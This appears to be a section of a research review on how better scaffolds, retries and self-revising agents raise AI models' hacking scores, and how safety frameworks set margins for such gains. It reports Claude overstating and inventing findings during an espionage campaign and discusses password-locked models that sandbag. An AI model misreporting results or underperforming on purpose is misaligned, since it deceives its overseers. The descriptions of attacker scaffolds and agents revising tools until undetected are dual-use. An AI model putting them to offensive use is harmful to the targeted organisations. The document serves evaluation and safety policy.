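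These results probably overstate how well the defences work. In one set-up the defender had full control of every machine from the start, and several of the researchers work for companies whose products they were testing. The attacker also could not learn from a defeat and return with a better agent. None of these studies tested an attacker that improves itself against a defender that reacts.

### Newer models

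*CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), the closest later test of the idea, supports Wei and colleagues' argument more strongly than their own data do. It lets an agent rewrite its own scaffold between attempts on the same target. After each failure, the model compresses the record of the attempt, diagnoses what went wrong and scores how far the agent got. It then edits the agent's strategy, rules for running commands, output filtering and library of specialised knowledge. Several versions of the agent compete, and only the most promising produce the next generation.

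Fan and colleagues used four open models, including Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. All four are much stronger than Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The tasks were NYU CTF, a set of 33 penetration tests, and 40 real vulnerabilities that the agent had to exploit with or without a description of the flaw. Averaged over all models and tasks, the unmodified agent solved 21% in one attempt, 28% in four and 29% in sixteen. The self-revising agent, also limited to sixteen attempts, solved 43% and used 17.5% fewer tokens than the unmodified agent did with sixteen attempts.

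A tester who measured pass@16 in Fan and colleagues' experiment would have missed 14 points, whereas one who measured pass@10 in Wei and colleagues' would have missed almost nothing. The most likely reason is that Fan and colleagues let the model rebuild most of the scaffold, while Wei and colleagues only let it add advice to its instructions. One NYU CTF challenge had been solved by only 4.1% of 1,096 human teams. The original agent used its whole budget on an approach that didn't work, but its third-generation descendant solved the challenge in 18 steps.

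Part of the 14 points may come from a weak start, because Fan and colleagues deliberately began with a minimal scaffold. They also compared the self-revising agent with six agents that human experts had designed for such tasks, and it beat the best of them by 14 points on average. The experts' agents had only four attempts each, but Fan and colleagues argue that more retries would have closed little of the gap.

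Stronger models did not clearly gain less from retries. Kimi-K2.5, which did best of the four models in a single attempt, gained 13 points over sixteen retries, about the same as the group. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support the expectation that this source of improvement will disappear as models get better.

All of this applies to targets that an attacker can try up to sixteen times. Against a stateful target, the attacker would need lessons that carry over from other targets, and those helped little. Fan and colleagues tested a method called ACE, which builds a written playbook from one set of tasks and applies it to others. With four attempts, it solved 26% of tasks on average, slightly less than the unmodified agent.

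The size of Wei and colleagues' gain cannot carry over directly to the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.6 solves 93% of Cybench in a single attempt, according to an Anthropic figure quoted by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, so no method could raise its score by 40%. Such a model also has little trouble with command formats or repetitive loops, which caused many of the older model's failures. Testers would have to look for the gain on tasks the model still mostly fails. Judging by AISI's token-budget curves, long attempts already help more on those tasks than they did for Qwen. It is unclear how much self-revision would add for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, since Fan and colleagues' models were much weaker.

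### Frameworks that attackers have built

Attackers have already put their own scaffolds around released models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company considers Chinese and state-sponsored targeted about 30 organisations in September 2025 and broke into a handful. The group built a framework around Claude Code that divided an operation into small tasks, passed them to separate copies of the model and tracked the results over several days. It connected the model to mostly standard open-source tools. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one typical sequence, the model worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

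The campaign also shows a weakness in the premise that hacking gives a clear signal. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check every claim. Testing a password is easy, but finding out whether supposedly secret documents were already public takes longer. Anthropic calls these false claims an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

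*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Most used the model to prepare attacks, and 69% used it to help develop malware or other tools. Only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network. The espionage group used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk, but it stood out because its scaffold let the model chain those techniques together. Technical skill only weakly predicted an account's risk score. Anthropic designed that score, and it included only accounts it knew enough about, so the percentages may not hold for attackers in general.

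Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, every class of attacker it had investigated over the preceding months, from state services to lone individuals, had adopted the 2025 group's way of working. Anyone can now download attack frameworks that reproduce much of the 2025 group's scaffold. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia also had agents check whether security products detected its tools and revise the tools until they went undetected. This is close to the loop that Wei and colleagues describe, because the agents got a clear signal and could retry freely before the group touched a victim.

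These cases are the most notable that Anthropic found, not typical ones, and the company can observe only the use of its own models. It judges how much AI contributed by the speed, scale and depth of an operation, not by comparing success rates with and without a framework. The reports therefore show that attackers do this work, but they contain no number that evaluators could use to set a safety margin.

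An attacker doesn't always need a budget. One criminal in the September report stole a company's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, while someone else paid for the tokens.

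## Why the estimates differ

Published estimates of the gain from better elicitation range from zero to 69 percentage points. METR (2026) moved Claude Opus 4.5 from a plain agent loop into Claude Code and found no improvement. Glazunov and Brand moved GPT-4 Turbo from Meta's prompt into the Naptime framework, and its score on buffer overflows rose from 2% to 71%. Both results can be right, because the studies started from different set-ups, changed different things and used models of very different strength.

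| Study | Model | Baseline | Change made | Gain | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR (2024) | GPT-4 | Basic loop, 30% | More tools, choice among eight actions | 8 points, not significant | Yes |
| METR | Opus 4.5, GPT-5 | METR's scaffolds | Claude Code, Codex | None detected | Yes |
| Wallace and colleagues | gpt-oss | Released model | Further training on hacking | Within margin of error | Yes, but retrained |
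| Glazunov and Brand | GPT-4 Turbo | Meta's prompt, 2% | Naptime | 69 points | Yes |
| Turtayev and colleagues | GPT-4o | Old scaffold, ten attempts, 50% | New scaffold, five attempts | 42 points | Yes |
| Semgrep | GPT-5.6 Sol | Weakest of three scaffolds | Strongest of the three | 6.5-fold | Yes |
| de Moor and Ziegler | GPT-5 | Older models in XBOW's platform, 55% | GPT-5 in the same platform | 24 points | No |
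| AISI | One recent model | 2.5 million tokens, 40-minute horizon | 50 million tokens | Horizon of 4 hours | Yes |
| Wei and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | One attempt, 58% | Retries and revised prompts | About 23 points | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Four open models | Sixteen attempts, 29% | Agent rewrites its scaffold | 14 points | Yes |
| AISI | Mythos Preview | First checkpoint, 3 of 10 | Newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | No |

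Nine of these eleven comparisons use the same model on both sides, but some of the best-known figures do not. Turtayev and colleagues compared their 95% on InterCode-CTF with an earlier 29% from Google DeepMind, which had tested Gemini 1.0 on a slightly different selection of tasks. The gap is 66 points, but it shrinks to 42 with GPT-4o on both sides. Since the nine fixed-model comparisons still range from zero to 69 points, comparing different models explains only part of the disagreement.

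### How good the baseline was

A gain can be large because the new set-up is excellent or because the old one was poor. In 2024, METR adapted an open-source LangChain agent for comparison, and the agent did very badly until METR added its own code to shorten long outputs and stop stuck commands. If a tester had published the first result and then fixed those two faults, they would have reported a big elicitation gain.

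The old InterCode-CTF scaffold limited models enough to outweigh large differences in their ability. With that scaffold, o1-preview, the strongest model Turtayev and colleagues tested, solved 57% of the tasks in one attempt. The much weaker GPT-4o mini solved 83% with the new scaffold, although it had five attempts and a plan written by o1-preview.

The two biggest gains in percentage points both started from set-ups like this, while METR's null result started from scaffolds that its staff had already debugged. This supports the view that a competent baseline leaves little room for improvement, at least on general computer work. Hacking may be different, because a loop that is competent in general can still lack something that a particular kind of attack needs. Fan and colleagues' self-rewriting agent beat agents that experts had designed for the same tasks, and Semgrep's range of results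 includes a product built for the type of flaw being tested.

### Whether commercial scaffolds reveal a hidden reserve

Many programmers think that models can do more in Claude Code and Codex than in simpler scaffolds. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* cites the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which many people called a step change. A major update to Claude Code came out at the same time, so people who adopted both could not tell which had helped. METR compared the scaffolds using the same model and found no advantage for Claude Code or Codex.

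Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion using more data. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which reports the accuracy and cost of 18 models on tests of programming, science and web browsing. It typically runs each model in a general scaffold and in one designed for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Claude models in Claude Code also did exceptionally well on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research.

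Part of the conflict again comes from the baseline. The leaderboard's general scaffold makes a model write Python code for every action, even a web search, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to that choice. The two groups also measured different things. METR gave its agents millions of tokens and measured which tasks they completed, so a scaffold that did the same work for far less money could still have scored the same as a more expensive one. Such a scaffold would matter far more to an attacker with little money than to one with plenty.

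Gundlach and colleagues also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after controlling for price and benchmark. This evidence is limited because most of the specialised scaffolds ran on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to separate the scaffold's effect from the benchmark's. Some scaffolds may also fit their benchmark too closely to help elsewhere, and none of the benchmarks tested hacking.

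If models had a lot of hidden skill, a good enough scaffold should bring an older model up to the level of a newer one. Vidoc came close to showing this with Opus 4.6 for finding flaws, but none of the re-tests included a similar comparison for building working attacks.

### How much agency training the model already had

METR attributed the small gain it measured in 2024 to OpenAI having already trained GPT-4 to act as an agent. The InterCode-CTF results partly fit this explanation. With the bad scaffold, GPT-4o solved 30% of the tasks in one attempt, and the better-trained o1-preview solved almost twice as many. Naptime's results conflict with it, because Naptime helped the weakest models least.

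These findings are compatible if models first become skilled enough to use tools and then, with further training, learn to manage without much help. Scaffolds would add most to models that can use tools but still need help. This is a conjecture, because no study in the table covers the whole range of models with the same pair of scaffolds.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved its tests from Vivaria, its own system, to AISI's open-source Inspect, and ran five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 showed no significant difference. The two newest models were among the least sensitive to the change of software, which fits the argument from training. But both sensitive models came from OpenAI and the other three from Anthropic, so the developer may matter more than the release date.

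Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that the same change of scaffold helped some models and hurt others on GAIA. They suggest that developers can train a model in their own scaffold and adjust the two together. If so, testing that model in any other scaffold could understate its ability, however much agency training it has had.

### Whether the agent can check its success

A high pass@k helps an attacker only if the attacker can tell which of the k attempts worked. McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of its answers was right. When they counted only the first or the last answer in runs without feedback, scores fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on the medical questions, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

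Outside feedback makes less difference to the final result when agents can run their own tests. On TerminalBench, models told whether each answer was right needed 5 submissions to get 90% of the gain from resubmitting, while models that weren't told needed 14. But feedback did not significantly raise the share of tasks they eventually solved. On SWE-Bench Pro, the increase was significant but modest, with resubmission adding 16 points with feedback and 12.7 without.

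McFadyen and colleagues could not make this comparison for hacking because AISI's cyber runs always gave feedback. Most of the hacking gains in the table also come from exercises where a flag or a crash confirms success, so they are a poor guide to attacks that lack such a signal.

### Whether the target allows retries

Two of the main studies use the word "stateful" in different senses, which can make their results on retries look contradictory. Wei and colleagues mean a target whose state carries over from one attempt to the next. McFadyen and colleagues call a task stateful if the agent works in an environment, such as a folder of code, that keeps the agent's changes during an attempt. Each new attempt starts with a fresh copy of that environment.

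McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a fixed number of tokens among ten attempts added 19 to 28 points on the two question-and-answer benchmarks but only 3 to 6 on the three stateful ones. The difference arises because an attempt at a programming task needs many tokens to make progress, so ten short attempts can all end too early, and not because targets lock attackers out. Ten short attempts began to outscore one long attempt at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, and at 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

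Retries helped so much in Wei and colleagues' study for the same reason. InterCode-CTF exercises are short, and an attempt of 20 rounds is often enough to finish one. On a cyber range with dozens of steps, each retry would take far more compute.

Limits on retries can also apply within an attempt. One of METR's tasks let the agent query an unknown function only a fixed number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code used most of its queries in an automated script that didn't print the answers. With unlimited queries, that mistake would have had almost no effect.

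### Whether the model can use a long run

In 2024, METR's GPT-4 agents had stopped improving by the time they had used 500,000 tokens. Two years later, all ten models on AISI's capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million. Some of this difference is due to the models being newer. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the two oldest models that McFadyen and colleagues tested levelled off earlier than the rest. AISI also cites MirrorCode, a test in which agents rebuild existing programs from scratch. One recent model used up to a billion tokens on it and made progress that earlier models could not.

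But a recent model is not enough for large gains from more computation. METR and AISI both tested Opus 4.5. A larger budget barely changed the model's time horizon on METR's mostly software-related tasks, yet Opus 4.5 was among the ten models still improving, perhaps slowly, on AISI's hacking tasks. The scaffolds and measures also differed, but the model's age cannot explain the contrast. Large gains seem to require both a model that can keep a long run on track and tasks that need a long run.

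### What counts as the same model

The choice of starting point can change the size of a gain several times over. In METR's 2024 experiment, GPT-4 gained 33 points measured from the raw model, but only 8 measured from OpenAI's finished product. The 8-point gain is the relevant figure for an OpenAI customer. A thief who stole the raw weights could in principle repeat some of the post-training, so the larger figure is closer to what the thief could gain.

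A developer's new checkpoint is a different source of improvement, because outsiders play no part in it. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint that AISI tested averaged 22 of the 32 steps on The Last Ones and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts. The newer checkpoint finished it in 6 of 10. If the two were equally good, a gap at least this large in the newer one's favor would still occur by chance almost one time in five. The newer checkpoint's 3 completions of Cooling Tower in 10 attempts are therefore stronger evidence of improvement.

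The improvement also came before release. Epoch AI explains that the weaker version was an internal checkpoint, and that the stronger one went to the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software, on 7 April. AISI's first published result described a weaker model than the partners received, so the improvement did not come from someone finding a way to get more from a released model.

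This confused the public debate about Mythos Preview. Some people who thought it was no better than GPT-5.5 were relying on tests of the early checkpoint, which was close to GPT-5.5. On an index that Epoch AI built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks, the version that partners received was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (uncertainty range 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months), though the ranges overlap.

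### Changes in the test that look like gains

A score can also move when nobody has touched the model or improved its scaffold. METR's Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 revision of its estimates, shows how far. These are the 50% time horizons before and after the revision:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
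| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

METR had enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, removing 15 old ones and revising 53 others, some of which had been confusing or easy to cheat on. It attributes the changes in its estimates mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and slightly to its switch to Inspect. On the new tasks, o3's time horizon was 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with Inspect, which supports the view that the switch mattered little. Most of the new estimates also fall within the old margins of error. A reader who saw GPT-5 at 138 minutes in one publication and 214 in another could still easily attribute the difference to better elicitation.

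Statistical choices can have a similar effect. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with no new runs. Developers also change their tests. OpenAI rebuilt the set-up for its capture-the-flag test between o3 and GPT-5, so Epoch AI separates the scores from before and after the change.

The influence of published solutions is harder to detect. Turtayev and colleagues noticed that an agent running GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes submitted flags from other tasks. Another agent used a web address from a different exercise, presumably remembered from training, and found that exercise's flag. A scaffold that allows more turns gives a model more chances to use such memories, and the result looks like greater hacking skill.

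Score ceilings usually hide gains. ExploitGym, which asks models to exploit 898 real flaws, estimates that only 60 to 70% of them allow the required kind of attack, so a model that scores 60% may have almost no room to score higher. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that even the enlarged task set is nearly saturated.

Counts of real flaws have no upper limit, but they rise with spending. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. Many of them had just gained access to Mythos Preview, along with up to $100 million in credits for using it. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding.

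### Which results get published

The bias toward publishing large gains affects reviews as well as single re-tests. Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains using published techniques, most of which were published because they worked. When METR tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4 in Claude Code during 2025, it saw no major improvement, and it mentioned those tests in a footnote to its 2026 comparison.

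A made-up case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose many teams re-test a model whose true gain is 5 points, and chance varies their results with a standard deviation of about 8 points. If only teams that find a gain above 15 points publish, about one in ten will publish, and their average result will be 19 points, nearly four times the true gain.

Gains as large as 42 or 69 points cannot be due to chance, but researchers choose to re-test benchmarks whose set-ups already look inadequate. Naptime and the InterCode-CTF work therefore give good evidence that a published test can badly understate a model's skill, but not of how much a typical test does so. Commercial interests can also bias estimates in either direction, since a company that sells scaffolds benefits from a large reported gain and a developer that wants to release a model benefits from a small one.

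## How evaluators and safety frameworks allow for later gains

Evaluators must decide whether a model is safe to release before they know how much more skill its users will unlock. Published gains range from zero to 69 points, so evaluators cannot take a standard margin from the literature. They can try to find the gains themselves before release, leave room for them below the danger threshold, or test again later. AI developers explain how they combine these methods in their safety frameworks, which are published policies on what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, included a numerical buffer. Anthropic dropped it a year later, and its 2026 policy contains no replacement.

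### Eliciting harder before release

In March 2024 METR published guidelines for scoring a model fairly. They aim to estimate the score the model would reach after a moderate amount of further work, without requiring the tester to do all of that work. METR wrote them to assess general autonomy, but the same steps can be applied to hacking.

The evaluator first gives the model basic training in following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. The evaluator also gives it the best scaffold available, which must at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks too long for its context window. The evaluator then runs the agent on a development set, which is a group of tasks that don't count toward the result. After reading the records to see why the agent failed, the evaluator makes improvements and runs it again. Keeping these tasks separate matters because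 a scaffold tuned on the test itself could score higher by fitting the quirks of its tasks.

METR sorts the failures by how easily someone could fix them:

| Kind of failure | Examples | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or submits an unchecked answer with most of its tokens left | Fix it, or count the run as a success |
| Tradeoff | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the development set and let any remaining failures stand |
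| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it on the development set and let any remaining failures stand |

Evaluators can stop tuning once they have removed all spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new types keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.

The evaluator then runs the test set. If a run fails for a spurious reason, METR allows the evaluator to fix the fault and rerun the task, fix it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 30 succeed, 20 fail for spurious reasons and 50 fail for real ones. Counting the spurious failures as successes gives a score of 50%. This is probably too high, because some of those 20 runs would have failed later for another reason. If half of them would have succeeded once repaired, rerunning them would give 40%. Counting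 them all as successes is therefore a quick, pessimistic substitute for repairs that somebody else may make after release. It also bases the allowance on this model's failures instead of an average from studies of other models.

METR's method targets the kind of fault behind some of the largest published gains. In the original InterCode-CTF tests, agents sometimes found the flag but ran out of turns before submitting it. Anyone reviewing the test records under METR's rules would have noticed this. METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do the work within a month, but acknowledged that correcting failures at test time may take a lot of labour.

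A harder problem is that the classification of a failure depends on the tools the model has. METR counts an arithmetic mistake as a real failure if the model couldn't run code, and as a tradeoff if it could have. In Meta's CyberSecEval 2, the model could not run anything, so a wrong guess about the size of a buffer would have looked like a real failure. Project Zero then gave the model a debugger, and most of those failures disappeared. METR's minimum requirement of a command line would have exposed that gap, but testers can't check for tools that nobody has thought of yet. METR accepts that some "real" failures may come from missing tools that would take a lot of work to identify or build.

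The sorting also gives a developer that wants to sell its model some room to influence the result. METR therefore wants an outsider to be able to read the test records and check the explanation for every failed run. If excluding or repeating runs makes the score much lower, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. It also suggests trying the whole procedure on a password-locked model, which is trained to act less capable than it is unless it is given a password. Good elicitation should recover the hidden ability without the password.

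At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. METR does not expect them to rule out every trick, since another team that tried a hundred strategies might find one that works within a week. It proposes checking the declarations by having another team try to beat the score, and by comparing the evaluators' forecasts with what agents later achieve. METR had not run a full evaluation under the guidelines when it published them.

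Testers often get too little time for all this. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 models in 2024 and could not confidently set an upper limit on their abilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

### From a score to a decision

A companion protocol by METR (2024) sets out how to get from test results to a decision. The evaluator groups tasks by the time they take a skilled person. Level 0 contains tasks of 1 to 4 minutes, level 1 tasks of 4 to about 15 minutes, and so on, with the times growing fourfold at each level up to level 6. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds up the averages to get a total L, and converts it into a time horizon in hours:

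H = 4^L / 60

A model with success rates of 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% on the first five levels, and zero on the other two, has an L of 3.34 and a horizon of about 1.7 hours. Because L is an exponent, better elicitation multiplies the horizon. A new scaffold that added 10 percentage points on each of five levels would raise L by 0.5 and so double the horizon, whatever it was before. (METR's later time horizons use a fitted curve instead.)

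The evaluator then adjusts the score for later gains and compares the result with the danger threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the developer's plans. For example, a developer that publishes the weights has to allow for fine-tuning by strangers. METR pointed to its GPT-4 experiment for rough estimates of the elicitation gap but gave no general figure. Its only bound was that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a further fourfold increase in training. By METR's later method, GPT-5 has a horizon of more than three hours, so that bound doesn't cover today's leading models.

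If a team at an AI developer spends a month on elicitation and cannot get much more out of a model, METR considers that moderately good evidence that nobody else will make huge gains without a large effort. But the team may have missed a simple trick, and general progress with agents may later make such gains easy.

The protocol's rule on computing budgets has held up better than its one-hour bound. METR recommends spending at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. If a hacking task takes an expert four hours at $50 an hour, the recommended minimum is $400 per attempt, while every attempt in AISI's trial with 50 million tokens cost less than $60. Unlike a fixed token cap, a budget in dollars also buys more tokens as prices fall. METR saw little point in spending much more because the agents of 2024 made poor use of extra computation, but this is no longer true of hacking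 agents. For dangerous tasks where one success in many attempts would be enough, METR suggested multiplying the budget by ten and letting the agent decide how to divide it between long and repeated attempts.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic's original policy required a sixfold safety margin in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in method. To show that a model had this margin, Anthropic would have had to estimate that a model trained with six times as much effective compute would still fall below the danger threshold. The policy also set aside 1% of compute for elicitation.

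Outsiders can use a stated number to check whether a company has kept to its policy. In this case, Anthropic itself found that it had not fully complied, and its running record of policy changes lists the first year's shortfalls (Anthropic, 2026). The tests in one domain were not explicitly designed to establish the buffer, and Anthropic relied on observation and rough predictions because it had no technique that could predict the buffer confidently. Some tests also lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N or prompts that make the model reason in writing. Anthropic judged that the risk it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

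Even a well-measured sixfold buffer might have been too small. Anthropic tests again after a fourfold increase in effective compute. Growth of that size between tests would leave a factor of only 1.5 for better scaffolds and fine-tuning. Toolformer's gain from learning to use tools was equivalent to more than 20 times as much training, although only on a few kinds of task.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced both numbers with general requirements. Its testers would match the effort expected of likely adversaries and estimate informally how further training and research might change the results. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company had found that specific methods soon go out of date and that the science of evaluation was too immature to set a precise buffer size.

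In the same revision that removed the numerical margin, Anthropic extended the maximum interval for re-testing after post-training improvements from three months to six. It had found the shorter interval made teams rush. One round of tests finished three days late, and Anthropic believed the delay had improved the elicitation. The longer interval may well have produced better tests, but it also gave outsiders twice as long to find improvements between them, which calls for a larger margin.

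Anthropic's July 2026 version moves further from fixed rules. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not hacking. For each threshold, Anthropic recommends that all developers make a "strong argument" for safety, but it does not commit to meeting all these recommendations if its competitors do not. Anthropic has acted on cyber risk, restricting access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, but the policy gives outsiders no threshold for judging such a decision.

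### Margins without numbers

Neither of OpenAI's two current frameworks has ever relied on a buffer like Anthropic's. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of a model. They use the model's strongest settings, a version that almost never refuses and the best scaffolds available, and they add fine-tuning if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound and promises to "incorporate this uncertainty" into its assessments, but gives no formula for doing so.

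This elicitation standard is demanding, and OpenAI has not always met it. Four months after adopting it, the company chose not to apply best-of-N scaffolding to all its tests of gpt-oss because it expected little gain. Even when evaluators are required to use the best scaffold, they must still judge which scaffolds are worth trying.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as still the foundation of its approach. In the new document, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety margins" and gives one example. If it cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having crossed it, even without direct evidence. OpenAI reasoned this way about Astra in August 2026.

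Such a rule works as a margin because the burden of proof falls on whoever claims the model is safe. It also lets OpenAI consider evidence that a score leaves out, such as how reliable the test was. But the company decides for itself what counts as ruling something out, and caution can be expensive because the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. That gives it a reason to accept weak evidence that a model is still below the threshold. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra had come near Critical, and that its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

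Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024 tied the safety margin to the testing schedule. The company planned "early warning evaluations", with a pass mark low enough to identify models that might reach a dangerous level before the next round of tests. The faster a model could improve in that time, the lower the mark should be. This is a sensible way to define a margin, but setting the mark requires a forecast of future gains, which researchers disagree about.

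The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, developers should add a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin should account for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but developers choose its size. OpenAI's Governance Framework is also the company's public summary of how it follows the Code.

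| Policy | Elicitation effort | Margin | Re-testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1% of compute | Sixfold effective compute | Every three months of post-training improvements |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Match likely adversaries | Informal estimates | Fourfold effective compute or six months of improvements |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | No fixed amount | A strong argument for safety, no number | Risk report every three to six months, extra analysis for some stronger models |
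| OpenAI, April 2025 | Approximate what the attacker could extract | Uncertainty considered, no number | When deployment changes significantly, or as techniques improve |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | – | Enough warning to last until the next test | Sixfold effective compute or three months of fine-tuning progress |

If a developer promises an "appropriate" margin, outsiders can hardly show that it broke the promise, because it can call a margin of any size appropriate. Anthropic's experience suggests that a fixed margin has its own weakness, because a company can promise one before anyone knows how to measure it. METR's protocol partly avoids both problems by requiring the evaluator to state an adjusted score, which others can later compare with what the model turned out to do.

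### Arguing that a model lacks the skill

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system is acceptable. Buhl, Korbak and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, which AISI published, show how a developer could build one from a model's inability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The developer lists the ways the model could cause harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for them, specifies the test conditions and links the results back to the claim of safety. In simplified form, the argument runs:

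1. The model can cause unacceptable harm only by helping with one of the listed kinds of attack.
2. A model that could help with such an attack could also solve the test tasks.
3. A model that could solve those tasks for an attacker would also have solved them for the testers.
4. The model did not solve them for the testers.

If all four statements are true, the model cannot cause unacceptable harm. Only the third concerns elicitation. It was false of Meta's buffer-overflow tests, which GPT-4 Turbo mostly failed until it had proper tools. It would also have been false of a test that capped Mythos Preview at 10 million tokens on The Last Ones. Writing out the argument forces the developer to defend the third statement and gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge, but it doesn't make the statement any truer.

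A developer can build a margin into the second statement by choosing tasks that are much easier than the attacks they stand in for. A model that fails easy tasks is probably far from managing the real attack, so the argument can hold despite some under-elicitation. But the leading models no longer fail easy tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 solves nearly all of Cybench, and OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. Developers of such models must rely mainly on safeguards, and inability arguments are more useful for smaller models and those with public weights.

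Developers also use a shortcut for models that are behind the leaders. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, calls it a relative capability assessment. If a new model consistently scores lower than an older one already considered safe, the developer may infer that the new one is safe too. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 partly followed this reasoning. The comparison has an advantage over an isolated score because the public has already had months to find better ways of using the older model.

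But a comparison can still fail if the test set-up hides the difference between the two models, as OpenAI's capture-the-flag tests may have done with GPT-5 and o3. A model that is safe on a company's servers can also be dangerous once people can download it, so evaluators who compare a hosted model with an open one have to allow for the fine-tuning that is possible only with the open one.

### Testers against everyone else

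A few people test a model for days or weeks before release, but thousands may try different prompts and scaffolds for months afterwards, and only one of them needs to find a good idea that spreads. An inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous capability, usually assumes that the testers tried about as hard as later users will. Critics object that this is almost never true.

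One proposed way to allow for later gains is to give testers advantages that later users lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or a version that does not refuse. A version without refusals only puts testers level with an attacker who has a working jailbreak. Fine-tuning gives them a lead over customers who can only send prompts, but not over someone who has the weights. A very large token budget puts them ahead of most criminals, at least until prices fall. Critics say that developers rarely give outside testers substantial advantages, for practical and commercial reasons, and that a company's own staff may already be using the model before the tests begin.

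Redwood Research reaches a more optimistic conclusion about some attackers. It argues that testers only have to outdo the people whose attacks they are trying to predict. Redwood thinks a red team (testers who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors would probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and that its members would probably be more skilled. If so, the terrorists will probably fail at anything the team fails at.

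Open-source developers together can still build a better scaffold than the red team, but when they publish it, the red team can read about it as soon as a lone attacker can. The red team therefore keeps its lead over that attacker if it tests again with the new method. Redwood calls a deployment stationary if the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and proposes treating the changing world as a series of short stationary periods, with a new test for each. Retesting works only while the model stays secure on the developer's servers, because the developer must be able to respond if a test shows that the model has become dangerous.

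The argument is convincing for lone attackers who rely on published methods. It is weaker for hacking than for terrorism, because many skilled professionals hack for money. A state intelligence service may employ more and better hackers than any red team, and it will not publish its scaffolds. Companies can keep good methods private too, as Palisade found when nine start-ups that build offensive AI tools declined to enter its competition. Anthropic's promise to match the efforts of likely adversaries therefore means little until Anthropic specifies which adversaries it means.

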